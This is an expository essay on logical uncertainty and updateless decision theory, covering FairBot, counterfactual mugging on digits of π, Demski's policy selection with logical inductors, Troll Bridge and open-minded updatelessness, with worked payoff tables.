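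Computer programs that can read each other's code could do something like this. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes programs that usually simulate their opponent and respond to the result, but occasionally act without simulating, so that the simulations don't go on forever. Suppose such a program cooperates outright 5% of the time, and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the resulting move. When it plays against a copy of itself, it starts a chain of simulations averaging 20 programs in length. The last one cooperates, each of the others copies the next, and both players get $2. A program that always defected against it would get $3 only 5% of the time and $1 otherwise, an average of $1.10. Each simulation serves as an earlier round, although there is only one real game.

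Levine also describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though neither has a first round to copy and they might seem bound to wait for each other forever. PA can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, which made it hard for proof-based agents to trust themselves, such a proof exists, so both cooperate. Two FairBots that search only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

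Treating a single game as repeated doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The folk theorem of game theory shows that almost any pattern of play can be stable in a repeated game, including one in which both players nearly always defect. It is also hard for a player to learn how the other behaves while teaching the other to behave better. A player that only learns can do badly. Demski reports that agents that use logical induction but consider only the payoff of their present decision tend towards correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by departing from its own part in the pattern. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. These agents learn from all the smaller versions of the game but never try to influence what their opponents learn from them.

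### Is there one logical time?

Demski calls logical time an "intuition pump" and says he isn't interested in a formal definition of it. A formal theory would have to explain which mathematical facts depend on which others, and he thinks an ordering in time would add nothing to that.

It would be hard to put all calculations in one order. The schoolgirl can find 17 × 24 by adding 340 and 68, or by subtracting 72 from 480. Her answer is later than 340 only if she uses the first method, so its place in the order depends on the method. Many pairs of calculations are also unrelated, so dependence alone doesn't put either one first.

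Some cases look like loops in logical time. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, as if each had chosen after seeing what the other did. Demski leaves open whether such loops can really exist or are a flaw in the models of game theory. They seem to break if an earlier reasoner can predict a later one only with some error, since the later one then always adds something new. The two FairBots are harder to explain this way, because each proves exactly what the other will do.

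Two agents may also disagree about what counts as earlier. A commenter on *Logical Time* imagines that the driver in the desert has just caught the traveller lying about whether he would pay. The traveller wants a second chance, but repeating his promise won't help, since he is the same person who lied. He needs to convince her that he has since thought about what happens to travellers who don't pay, and that he won't talk himself out of paying during the drive. If they both imagined the same series of earlier meetings, he could prove that he had learned from it by mentioning a detail, as people do to show that they remember a real event. But nothing ensures that they imagine the same series, and either of them might gain by imagining a different one.

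## Can an agent choose as if it had not yet done a calculation?

Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a digit of π instead of a coin toss, and the digit is so far along that nobody has calculated it. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays $1,000 to an agent that would have paid on an even digit. Before anyone does the calculation, a policy of paying still has an expected value of $450. The agent then works out that the digit is even, and the predictor asks for the money.

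To pay, the agent has to keep judging its policies as if it hadn't done the calculation. It can often do this by letting an earlier stage of its reasoning choose the policy. But nobody has a satisfactory account of what it means for the agent to suppose that the digit is odd.

### What would follow if the digit were odd?

A story in which the coin lands tails is consistent, but one in which an even digit is odd contains a contradiction, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence. An agent that has proved the digit even can therefore derive both that the predictor would pay $1,000 if the digit were odd and that it would pay nothing. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* describes the orthodox view that every conditional that starts from an impossibility is true. Whales are mammals by nature, so on this view it is true both that they would behave differently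 if they were fish and that they would behave the same.

People nevertheless seem to reason well from some impossible suppositions. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can work out how P = NP would undermine the encryption that protects the internet, and our reasoning would still look sound if someone proved the claim false.

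One of the two attempts represents each algorithm as a node in a graph. To evaluate an action, the agent sets the node for its own algorithm to that action and traces the consequences. This works well in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, because one node determines both players' actions. But nobody has a rule for how far the change should spread, such as whether it should affect an opponent who has only a rough model of the agent.

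The other attempt uses proofs in PA. The agent first looks for an action that it can prove leads to the best outcome, as in Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem. Suppose we use this method to advise a program that always outputs Low, where High would earn 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. PA proves that the program doesn't output Medium, so it also proves that if the program outputs Medium, it earns 3. If the search tries Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

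An agent that applies the method to its own choice avoids this error. If it found a proof that it won't take some action, it would also have a proof that the action brings the best outcome, so it would take that action or another that really does bring the best outcome. The digit doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent has no such protection there.

*[Sketch] Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* proposes that a supposition of this kind is valid for an agent if it is consistent with what the agent knows. The schoolgirl could then ask what would follow if 17 × 24 were below 400, but only until she worked out the product. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* suggests that an agent should suppose that it has different code, rather than that its code gives a different output. This removes the contradiction from suppositions about the agent's own choices, but an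 agent with different code would still find the same digit.

Martín Soto raised a further difficulty in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a 2023 report with Demski. In the original mugging, a predictor can simulate the agent, tell the simulated agent that the coin landed heads, and see whether it pays. If the digit is odd and the predictor tells the simulated agent that it is even, the agent can do the calculation itself, find that the digit is odd, and conclude that it is in a simulation. To prevent this, the predictor would have to alter the calculation inside the agent's head, and Soto argues that there is no principled way to decide which part of the agent's computation to alter.

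One reply from 2026 is that some part of the agent's computation must be working out the parity, even if we can't say which. The agent can then treat that part's result as one more piece of evidence that might be wrong, so it never has to take an impossible world seriously. But the chance of a mistake is too small to justify paying. If the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that it has miscalculated, the odd case adds a tenth of a cent to the value of paying, and paying costs about $100. The agent can justify paying only if it goes back to the odds it had before the calculation.

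The difficulty doesn't arise if the predictor is unsure of the answer. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a predictor that is more powerful than the agent but doesn't know one bit that the agent knows. The predictor gives each value of the bit a probability of one half, so it can consider both without contradiction. The agent can take $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. An agent that acts on everything it has calculated takes the $10 when the bit is 0, so it misses the reward when the bit is 1.

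### Policy selection

An agent can put itself in the same position as this predictor by choosing its policy before it knows the answer. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski gives a procedure for an agent that has time to run a logical inductor, the market in mathematical sentences, for *n* days:

1. Run the inductor for only *f*(*n*) days, where *f*(*n*) is much smaller than *n*. It could be log *n*, for example.
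2. List some candidate programs, each of which takes the prices on day *n* and outputs an action.
3. Use the early prices to estimate how much utility the agent would get by adopting each candidate, and choose the one with the highest estimate. On rare occasions, choose a candidate at random instead.
4. Run the inductor until day *n*, give its prices to the chosen program, and do what the program outputs.

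Writing *m* for *f*(*n*), the third step chooses

argmaxₚ Eₘ(U(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m* and policy(*x*) = *p*),

where *p* ranges over the candidate programs. The formula has *x* in place of *n* because on day *m* the market may not yet trade sentences long enough to mention *n*. It therefore estimates how well a program would do in whichever problem has its policy chosen on day *m*. The program can look at the details of the actual problem later.

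The random choices, known as exploration, let the agent correct its mistakes. Without them, an agent that wrongly expected a $10 prize to hurt it might always take $5 instead and never find out. The list of candidates also has to grow slowly. If it contained many programs that the market had hardly begun to assess, the one with the highest estimate would probably be overrated. A trader could profit by betting against all the top candidates, which would bring the estimates down, but only if the list grew slowly enough for the trader to keep up.

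In the mugging, the relevant candidates are "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked". If the digit is too hard to calculate in *f*(*n*) days, the early market prices "the digit is even" at about 50 cents and values paying at $450. By day *n*, the inductor may have calculated that the digit is even, but the chosen program still pays.

The agent can still use what it calculates later. If someone offered it a simple bet on the digit at even odds, the early market would select the program "find the parity and bet on it". Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could just look for muggings at the start and commit as soon as it detected one. Demski replied that an inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging, and that information doesn't divide neatly into what an agent should use and what it should ignore.

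The procedure also resists a kind of blackmail that works on EDT agents. A predictor sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has struck, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An EDT agent that gets the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that the disaster has not struck. The early market compares the policies of paying and refusing before any letter arrives. The disaster is equally likely under both, so the agent refuses.

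### Choosing too early or too late

If *f* grows quickly, the early market may already have calculated the digit, and the agent then refuses to pay. A slower *f* lets the agent also pay on digits that are easier to calculate, but it leaves the choice to a market that has calculated less. Suppose an inductor needs 100 days of trading before its estimates are sensible. If *f*(*n*) is the square root of *n*, the agent chooses sensibly once it can run the inductor for 10,000 days. If *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, it needs about 10³⁰ days. Demski calls this a real trade-off, because an agent that pays on easier digits also has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously.

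He illustrates the problem with a mugging based on whether a 100-digit number is prime. The predictor asks the agent for $100 if the number is composite. If the number is prime, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had it been composite. The value of paying depends on how much of the calculation the agent has done.

| What the agent knows about the number | Chance that it is prime | Value of paying |
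|---|---|---|
| Only its length | 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| It is not divisible by 2 | 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| It is not divisible by 2 or 3 | 1 in 77 | +$31 |
| It is composite | 0 | −$100 |

The gamble is bad if the agent checks nothing, good if it checks a little, and a certain loss if it checks everything. The procedure has no rule for stopping at the third row.

Sometimes even the earliest stage of an agent's reasoning includes too much knowledge. Demski imagines a designer who examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. Planting flowers is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. An agent that chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists will plant them. But if its first beliefs include facts about itself from which it can infer that it exists, even the earliest market's prices reflect only the downside of planting.

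The choice of program is also final. Demski thinks the program would probably have no reason to replace itself with an equally fast one, since it could look up what the inductor expects the other program to do and do that. But the agent still couldn't keep thinking about which policy to use. He calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", though one that solves more problems than any other he knows of.

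Soto and Demski also tried adding more stages, so that a very early market chooses how a slightly later one will choose. In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Soto says that the extra stages protect more against harmful information but also lead the earliest market to make more silly decisions.

### Troll Bridge

Changing *f* doesn't help with Troll Bridge, a problem in which an agent earns 10 if it crosses a bridge and 5 if it stays where it is. If the agent crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent earns 0. An outside observer can see that the agent should cross on purpose and earn 10.

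Demski sketches a proof, based mainly on Sam Eisenstat's ideas, that an agent using policy selection will eventually refuse to cross. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it earns 0".

1. Suppose that the early market has a proof of C when it chooses the policy.
2. It then expects the agent to earn 0 by crossing and 5 by staying, so it chooses a policy of staying.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
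4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent earns 0.
5. So if C has a proof, C is true. The agent can follow this reasoning too, which means it can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true".
6. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove C.
7. The early market finds this proof and chooses a policy of staying.

Step 2 assumes that the early prices are roughly consistent, which they will be if *n* is large enough.

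Sentence C is true, but only because the agent never crosses on purpose. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent now crosses only when exploring, and the bridge does blow up then. Optimistic early prices don't help for long either, because they fall when the market finds the proof, and a slower *f* only delays this.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted the argument. He suggested looking at a market in which a trader who wants to cross starts with 90% of the money. Demski answered that this trader would lose all its money when the theorem prover began to prove that crossing is bad, at least if the market treats a sentence as certain once the sentence is proved. He agreed that the point needed more checking.

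The argument also works without exploration. In *Troll Bridge*, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Suppose the agent uses PA and the troll destroys the bridge only if PA is inconsistent. If the agent proved that crossing would destroy the bridge and then crossed, PA would have to be inconsistent, and the troll would destroy the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing would destroy the bridge. It is reasoning as if crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent, which Demski calls "arguably wrong". *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* had already described the same problem without a troll. One action earns 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other always earns 5.

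One objection is that the argument depends on what the agent is programmed to do when it finds no proof. Demski replies that an agent's good sense shouldn't depend on such a detail, and that one can always redesign the troll to match the code. Perhaps we still can't expect an agent to reason correctly about a troll that examines its reasons. But the failure is more worrying than a bad early guess, because thinking more leads the agent to turn back.

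### Can an agent know that a digit is hard?

In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski explains why the mugging is harder than agent simulates predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can calculate the prediction. In that version, an agent that commits early to taking one box ends up richer itself, whatever odds it started with. In the mugging, the gain goes to another possible self, and the agent no longer believes in that self by the time it pays. Whether paying is a good policy therefore depends on the agent's prior, and it is unclear what prior an agent should have over the results of calculations.

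In the comments, Vladimir Slepnev analyses the mugging with proofs of three lengths. The agent searches short proofs, and the predictor searches medium-length ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent. Determining the digit takes a long proof. If the digit is even, paying costs the agent $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided it can prove that "if the digit is even, the agent pays". The agent looks for short proofs of what each choice earns in the two cases, and makes the choice with the higher total.

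A short proof shows that paying earns −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, a total of $9,900. Refusing could do better only if the predictor could prove that if the digit is even, the agent pays. But if the agent refuses, the predictor can also prove that the agent refuses. Together, these proofs would show that the digit is odd, which we assumed only a long proof can settle, so the agent pays.

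Slepnev wasn't satisfied with this result, because the agent doesn't know that the digit is hard to calculate, although we do. The agent can't rule out a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. If there were one, the predictor could prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays" about any agent, and would also reward agents that refuse. To exclude this possibility, the agent would have to prove that medium-length proofs never lead to a contradiction, which it can't do with short proofs. It pays only because it can't work out what refusing would earn. Slepnev's general objection is that an agent too weak to calculate the digit can't prove that the calculation is hard either.

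Demski replied that the agent doesn't need a proof. It can guess that the digit is hard from experience with similar digits, or from the assumptions cryptographers rely on. If it can't tell, it should allow for some chance that the predictor will work out the answer. With the original prizes, paying costs $50 in expectation and gains up to $500, so it remains the better policy unless the agent is more than 90% confident that, if the digit is odd, the predictor will find this out and reward everyone.

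Slepnev granted that a logical inductor might quickly become confident that the digit was hard. The agent could then spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and run it, which is essentially policy selection. Demski pointed out that the inductor's early beliefs might still lead the agent to choose a terrible program.

Another commenter thought the agent should also consider how the predictor chose its statement. Suppose it says, "I would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4." Few people would want to pay after hearing that. A predictor that searches for complicated falsehoods never has to hand over a prize, so the agent should refuse to pay it even when the agent can't tell that the statement is false. But if the predictor is equally likely to choose a truth, it may be worth paying even when the statement is obviously false, as part of a policy that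 earns more on average. Considering how the predictor chooses replaces some of the agent's uncertainty about mathematics with ordinary uncertainty about the predictor, for which it is easier to have a sensible prior.

### What the predictor leaves unchanged

An agent might not have to choose a stage if it had a good prior from before it had seen any mathematics. *Universal Inductors* proposed a variant of the logical inductor for this purpose. The variant learns theorems by conditioning on them, as a Bayesian reasoner learns from observations, instead of being given a growing list of proved sentences. An agent could then try to judge its policies before conditioning on anything.

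But *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains that a universal inductor is uncertain about which logical theory it is in, not about the results of computations. If it has run long enough and has seen enough of the early digits of π, it can predict distant digits without seeing any theorem about them.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) works out what an agent with a powerful universal inductor would do in the mugging. If the digit is odd, the agent knows this and expects nobody to ask it for money. A policy of paying therefore costs it almost nothing, so it adopts the policy and collects the prize. If the digit is even, it knows the prize is not real, so it refuses. It couldn't do better, but it succeeds only if the predictor's simulation of it also calculates the true digit.

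A predictor would find it hard to fool this agent completely. Some of the inductor's traders calculate π by well-known methods, and others by methods nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data or estimate the digits by random sampling, and some report an error if anyone tampers with them. To give all of them the wrong digit, the predictor would have to falsify one area of mathematics after another.

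If the predictor alters only the most obvious calculations, the result depends on how the agent happens to calculate. Suppose the digit is odd, and the predictor simulates two agents in a world where it is supposed to be even. The first agent's methods are obscure, so the predictor fails to alter them, and the agent still believes the digit is odd and pays. The predictor does alter the second agent's methods, so that agent believes the digit is even and refuses to pay. In reality, only the first agent gets the prize, although both would do the same thing in every real situation. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair because it rewards agents for how they think and not for what they do. The tiling theorems for UDT rule out similar problems by assumption. But the charge of unfairness doesn't apply if the predictor is also unsure of the digit, because it then doesn't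 need to alter anyone's calculations.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* also argues that, before choosing its policy, an agent should learn as much as it can about anything that stays the same in the case the predictor imagines. Suppose the mugging costs $1, the prize is $2, and the agent can look at a clue that is equally likely to favour either outcome and is right 75% of the time. If the agent always pays, it can expect to gain 50 cents. If the predictor keeps the clue the same when it imagines the other outcome, the agent can expect 62.5 cents by paying only when the clue favours the prize. If the predictor changes the clue to match the imagined outcome, paying only on a favourable clue is no improvement, and the agent should choose its policy before looking.

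Demski and colleagues make the same point with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. The predictor tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. If it rewards the agent according to what the agent would do after *these* demonstration tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. With a demand of $100 and a prize of $1,000, the agent should pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If ten demonstration tosses all land heads, the chance is 11/12, so it should refuse. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have done after any series of demonstration tosses, the agent should pay whatever tosses it has seen.

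Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations in the same way, acting on the results whenever this does no harm. Poor early beliefs would then matter less, because later thinking could correct most of them.

### When the news is the result of thinking

To apply this rule to calculations, an agent must be able to specify what it has learned by thinking. But an hour of thought may shift its probabilities for thousands of sentences without adding any to those it knows are true. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete list of probabilities as the observation. An entry in the policy then has the form "if these are my probabilities, pay".

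To compare policies in advance, the agent needs probabilities for the different lists of prices it might have later. But a sentence that states a whole list is far longer than any sentence on the list, and at any given time a logical inductor has priced only finitely many sentences, so it has no useful probabilities for its future list as a whole.

Soto and Demski's 2023 report added conditions to logical induction to define a version of UDT for it. They had hoped that an agent could gain the full benefit of new information and also the strategic benefit of ignoring it. Soto came to think that this is impossible by definition. In *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* (2024), he writes that an agent whose actions depend more on what it learns can respond better in some situations, but others can sometimes exploit it. Demski and colleagues say that the report's version of UDT is "not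 a very good one" and that it didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

Their own 2025 paper starts from Eisenstat's unpublished proposal, *Bayesian logical induction*. Eisenstat takes an inductor whose prices already obey the basic rules of probability. For instance, the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1. He keeps the prices of short sentences, apart from some rounding, and sets new prices for sentences that are too long for anyone to be trading, including those that describe future price lists. The new prices must satisfy two conditions.

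First, if the agent supposes that tomorrow's list will be *Q*, it must give every sentence the probability that *Q* gives it. Its probabilities today must also be the average of tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is:

P(φ) = Σ P(tomorrow's list is *Q*) × *Q*(φ),

where φ is any sentence and *Q*(φ) is the price that *Q* gives it. Suppose the agent expects to have nearly settled the digit by tomorrow. It might give a probability of one half to a list that prices "the digit is even" at 98 cents, and one half to a list that prices it at 2 cents. Today's price must then be 50 cents. When tomorrow's prices arrive, the agent conditions on having that list, so the result of a day's thinking becomes an ordinary Bayesian observation.

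These conditions are too weak. An agent could satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then have given every real change a probability of zero, although its other beliefs probably imply that prices do change. Demski and colleagues also suggest replacing the rounded lists with a continuous range, but they say beliefs about long sentences need further conditions.

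To use UDT, an agent must forecast its own probabilities and also work out what would follow if its policy had a certain entry. In the mugging, it has to see that if it pays on lists that give the digit as even, the predictor will reward it on lists that give the digit as odd. It may be confident of the general rule that the predictor rewards anyone who would pay, yet have no sensible belief about a policy entry that takes millions of symbols to write down. Soto proposed requiring an agent to believe each instance of a general rule at least as strongly as the rule itself, however long the instance is. Demski and colleagues add that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would make UDT 1.0 work for an agent that learns by thinking, but they haven't proved it.

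## From how early a state of information should the policy be chosen?

An agent that chooses its policy too late already knows that the coin landed heads or that the digit is even, so it refuses to pay. But if it chooses too early, its beliefs may be so poor that its plan is worthless. Both problems arise in Demski's mugging on a 100-digit number, where paying is a good gamble only for an agent that has done some but not all of the calculation. In the comments under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski says he sees no clear line between being "too updateless" and "not updateless enough".

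### Who receives the gain

The exact standpoint matters less in some problems, such as the agent-simulates-predictor problem, which *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls an *all-upside* case. The agent that decides is also the one that ends up richer, so any standpoint works if the agent understands the problem but can't yet calculate the prediction.

Counterfactual mugging is a *mixed-upside* case, because the agent that pays is $100 poorer and only another possible self gains. If the standpoint gives the prize a probability of *q*, paying is worth

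1,000*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 1,100*q* − 100,

which is positive only when *q* is above 1/11. A standpoint that puts *q* at 1/2 values paying at $450, and one that puts it at 1/20 values it at −$45. So the agent needs a standpoint with the right odds as well as an early one.

Demski notes that a theory can solve the all-upside cases without requiring the agent to pay in the mugging, as an earlier proposal called asymptotic decision theory did. He suggests one mechanism with firm guarantees for the all-upside cases and another that offers a looser compromise for the rest. Gauthier's test for plans makes a similar distinction, since the hitchhiker's plan passes it and the mugging victim's doesn't.

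A commenter objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both kinds of case. An agent that calculates that the box is empty and still takes only that box gets nothing, and the million goes to a self that finds the box full. On this view, the cases differ because a one-boxer can make its own situation impossible, since a good predictor would not have left its box empty. The mugger's coin has landed heads whatever the agent does. Demski accepted this and restated his distinction. An all-upside choice rules out some possibilities and is certain to be an improvement, while a mixed-upside choice is a gamble. The distinction is useful when nobody knows what the odds should be, as with calculations.

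Another commenter thought it a waste of time to study theories that stop at the all-upside cases. An agent using ordinary expected-utility reasoning would accept an offer today to become one that pays tomorrow, so an AI able to rewrite itself would soon drop any theory under which it wouldn't pay. Demski replied that full updatelessness may be impossible for an agent that is uncertain about mathematics. If so, we would have to work out what we wanted from updatelessness and get that some other way.

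### Mugging with evidence

A poor standpoint does less damage if the policy can still use later evidence. An example from Demski and colleagues shows when the policy should do so. The predictor tosses a coin of unknown bias a few times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. Every bias is equally likely at the start, so after *k* heads in *n* demonstration tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is *p* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

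Suppose that when the coin lands tails, the predictor asks only what the agent would have done on heads after *these* demonstration tosses. With the usual $100 and $1,000, a policy of paying after them is worth

1,000(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 1,000 − 1,100*p*,

which is positive when *p* is below 10/11.

Now suppose that on tails the predictor pays the prize with a probability equal to the total chance that the agent would have paid, across every series of demonstration tosses it might have seen. If a series has prior probability P, being willing to pay after it raises the chance of the prize by P. The coin lands tails half the time on average, so this willingness brings in an expected ½ × 1,000 × P dollars and costs an expected 100 × *p* × P. Dividing the difference by P gives an expected net gain of 500 − 100*p* dollars each time the agent sees the series, which is never less than $400.

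| Demonstration tosses | Chance of heads next | Value of paying if the predictor considers the same tosses | Value of paying if it averages over all series |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | +$450 | +$450 |
| 8 heads in 8 | 9/10 | +$10 | +$410 |
| 9 heads in 9 | 10/11 | $0 | +$409 |
| 10 heads in 10 | 11/12 | −$8 | +$408 |

With the averaging predictor, the agent should keep paying after a hundred heads in a row, because paying then helps it win prizes after different series. This depends on the predictor weighting each series by its *prior* probability. If the predictor used the coin's real bias, a long run of heads would get little weight when tails is likely, and the values would return to those in the third column.

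The agent should therefore behave as if it had updated on the demonstration tosses when the predictor's reasoning updates on them, and not otherwise. Demski and colleagues generalise this by splitting expected utility into branches:

E(*u* | φ) = Σ P(*o* | φ) × E(*u* | φ, *o*),

where φ says that the agent takes some action on seeing a particular observation, and the sum runs over everything it might observe. If φ has almost no effect on the value of the other branches or on the probability of any branch, the agent can look at its own branch alone, as an updating agent does. These are the two assumptions under which updating was harmless. An agent using UDT departs from updating only where its prior contains a reason to.

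If the same holds for calculations, as they hope, an agent facing the mugging on a 100-digit number should rule out 2 and 3 as factors if the predictor rules them out before imagining that the number is composite. The agent then wouldn't need its own stopping rule. But it has to know from its early standpoint how the predictor reasons, and a logical inductor's early beliefs about that are unreliable.

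### The agent's ignorance or the predictor's

If the predictor's reasoning determines what the agent should update on, perhaps the agent should use the predictor's probabilities too. This came up in the exchange about the predictor whose prize depends on the second prime number being 4, where a commenter wanted the agent to consider how the predictor had chosen its statement. To do that, the agent would have to set aside its knowledge that the predictor would ask this question, and the commenter was unsure how much else it should set aside. Starting from an earlier state of information, perhaps as early as the initial conditions of the universe, could change the answer.

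Demski objected to relying on the predictor's state of ignorance. The point of UDT is that an agent has no reason to change its policy if it chose that policy by its *own* prior. The same isn't true of a policy chosen by the predictor's beliefs. Suppose the predictor asks for $10 and offers $1 million in a world it thinks quite likely, but the agent's prior gives that world one chance in a million. By the agent's prior, paying has an expected loss of about $9.

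Demski then had second thoughts. The predictor might decide whether to award the prize by simulating the agent with a prior altered to make the prize world look likely. The real agent would like this copy to pay. Demski considered calling the problem unfair, since no agent can do well if others may edit its mind as they please. He proposed that an agent is inconsistent only if it regrets decisions that result from changes it could foresee in its normal operation. Under this test, it would be fair to show a copy evidence that the agent expects it might see, but not to give the copy a different prior.

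Even then, the agent and the edited copy might cooperate. In the world with the prize, the copy controls whether the agent gets it, and in the world where the predictor demands money, the agent controls whether the copy gets what it cares about. Each could pay for the other's sake, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But this gives the agent no reason to pay a predictor that it expects to ask for money nearly every time. Demski calls such a predictor "a cheapskate not worth dealing with". The commenter came to agree that one probably shouldn't pay when the condition is that the second prime is 4, unless the predictor dramatically edits the simulated mind.

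*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raises a third possibility, that the relevant ignorance is the programmer's. A programmer could give the agent a "logical prior" over mathematical statements that encodes what the programmer was unsure of when writing the code. This would answer a complaint against Meacham's ur-priors, because a real person once held these probabilities and had a reason to want the agent to act on them. However, two programmers with the same goals could then build agents that behave differently in the mugging, just because one programmer had looked up the digit.

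### Possibilities the agent had never thought of

A prior may also leave something out. Halfway through a board game, a player may discover a rule that she had never thought of, and so had never assigned any probability. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) is about what an updateless agent should do after such a discovery. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its plan, unless the new rule forbids the planned move. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, had it known of the possibility. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior among those that fit what it has already done.

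The example is a version of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A predictor foresees how Rosa will respond to each of its moves, and then moves first. Suppose she gets 1 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor swerves if it foresees that she will drive straight no matter what it does, so she plans to do that and expects to get 1. Then the predictor drives straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are reckless and never swerve.

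If Rosa should have given recklessness a probability of *c* from the start, always driving straight was worth (1 − *c*) − 10*c* = 1 − 11*c*. Giving way to anyone who drives straight was worth −1, since an ordinary predictor would have taken advantage of it. Giving way is therefore the better policy if *c* is above 2/11. If she thinks she should have given the two kinds of driver equal odds, *c* is 1/2, so she swerves.

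This differs from updating. If she decides that *c* should have been 1/20, driving straight was worth 0.45 in advance, so she keeps going and crashes. An updating driver would swerve at any value of *c*, because an ordinary predictor that had foreseen her plan would already have swerved.

Others can exploit an open-minded agent. If Rosa will swerve once she thinks of reckless drivers, an ordinary predictor can drive straight at her to make her think of them. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded driver would have got 1. *Open-minded updatelessness* defines a second version of the agent that revises its plans except where doing so would let others exploit it. But if the other driver is equally likely to be reckless or an ordinary predictor, this version still drives straight, which is worth −4.5 by the revised prior, compared to −1 for swerving. In general, no agent can guarantee both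 that its policy is best in advance by its revised prior and that nobody can exploit its discoveries. *Open-minded updatelessness* favours the first guarantee, because a driver who had known about reckless drivers all along would also have given way.

One critic in the comments thought this missed the purpose of commitment, since any way of revoking a promise makes it less valuable. The critic suggested that Rosa could have reserved some probability from the start for possibilities she hadn't thought of. The reply was that a reserve might stop her from making a rash plan, but she still wouldn't know what to do once a particular possibility came to mind. A second critic imagined someone threatening open-minded agents. These agents won't update on the threat, but hearing it will make them aware of a possibility, and they will give in. The defenders answered that this only gives others a reason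 to tell an agent things it would have wanted to know at the start. That answer is little help to an agent that has been threatened and wishes it had never been the sort to give in.

An open-minded agent might choose to close its mind to save computation, to avoid beliefs it expects to acquire but doesn't now endorse, or to make itself easier for others to predict. An open-minded agent also needs a way to revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. A detective who thinks the butler is twice as likely as the cook to be the murderer keeps that ratio when she first thinks to suspect the gardener. But the rule fails if the new possibility changes the relative probabilities of the old ones, as it might if she realizes there could be a secret passage from the kitchen.

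An original proposer of open-minded updatelessness later explained, in a comment on *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, that they had two reasons for revision in mind. An agent might think of a new possibility, or it might reflect on the principles by which anyone should set a prior. Such reflection could change the odds of possibilities the agent already knew about.

### Paying forever for one toss

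*In Defense of Open Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) begins with a predictor that returns every week, forever, to ask for $100 because of the *same* coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have brought $10,000 every week in which the agent would have paid. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 each week, so UDT pays forever. Demski expects many readers who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

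He thinks the unease points to a hidden assumption. When people say that UDT pays the mugger, they take the agent's prior from the description of the problem. A real agent has to learn what problem it faces, so its prior must cover many possible worlds, some of which may be strange. In Demski's example, the agent gives a probability of one half to living in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully everywhere else. UDT then refuses to pay muggers on Earth, even after years of evidence that there are no lizards. Even a probability of one in a thousand would be enough if the lizards' reward were worth $1 million, since that would outweigh the expected gain of $450 from the ordinary mugging.

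Demski states a condition, *Eventual Learning*, that would prevent this. At time *t*, the agent follows UDT with its prior updated on everything it had observed by some time *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) grows without limit. Suppose *f*(*t*) is half of *t* and the agent learns how the coin landed in week 10, when the predictor first calls. It pays through week 19 and stops in week 20, when the updated prior first includes the result. But if the predictor tossed a new coin each week, the agent would never stop paying, because in week 40, for example, the updated prior would include only the tosses up to week 20. The delay lets the agent learn that there are no lizards and still pay for recent tosses.

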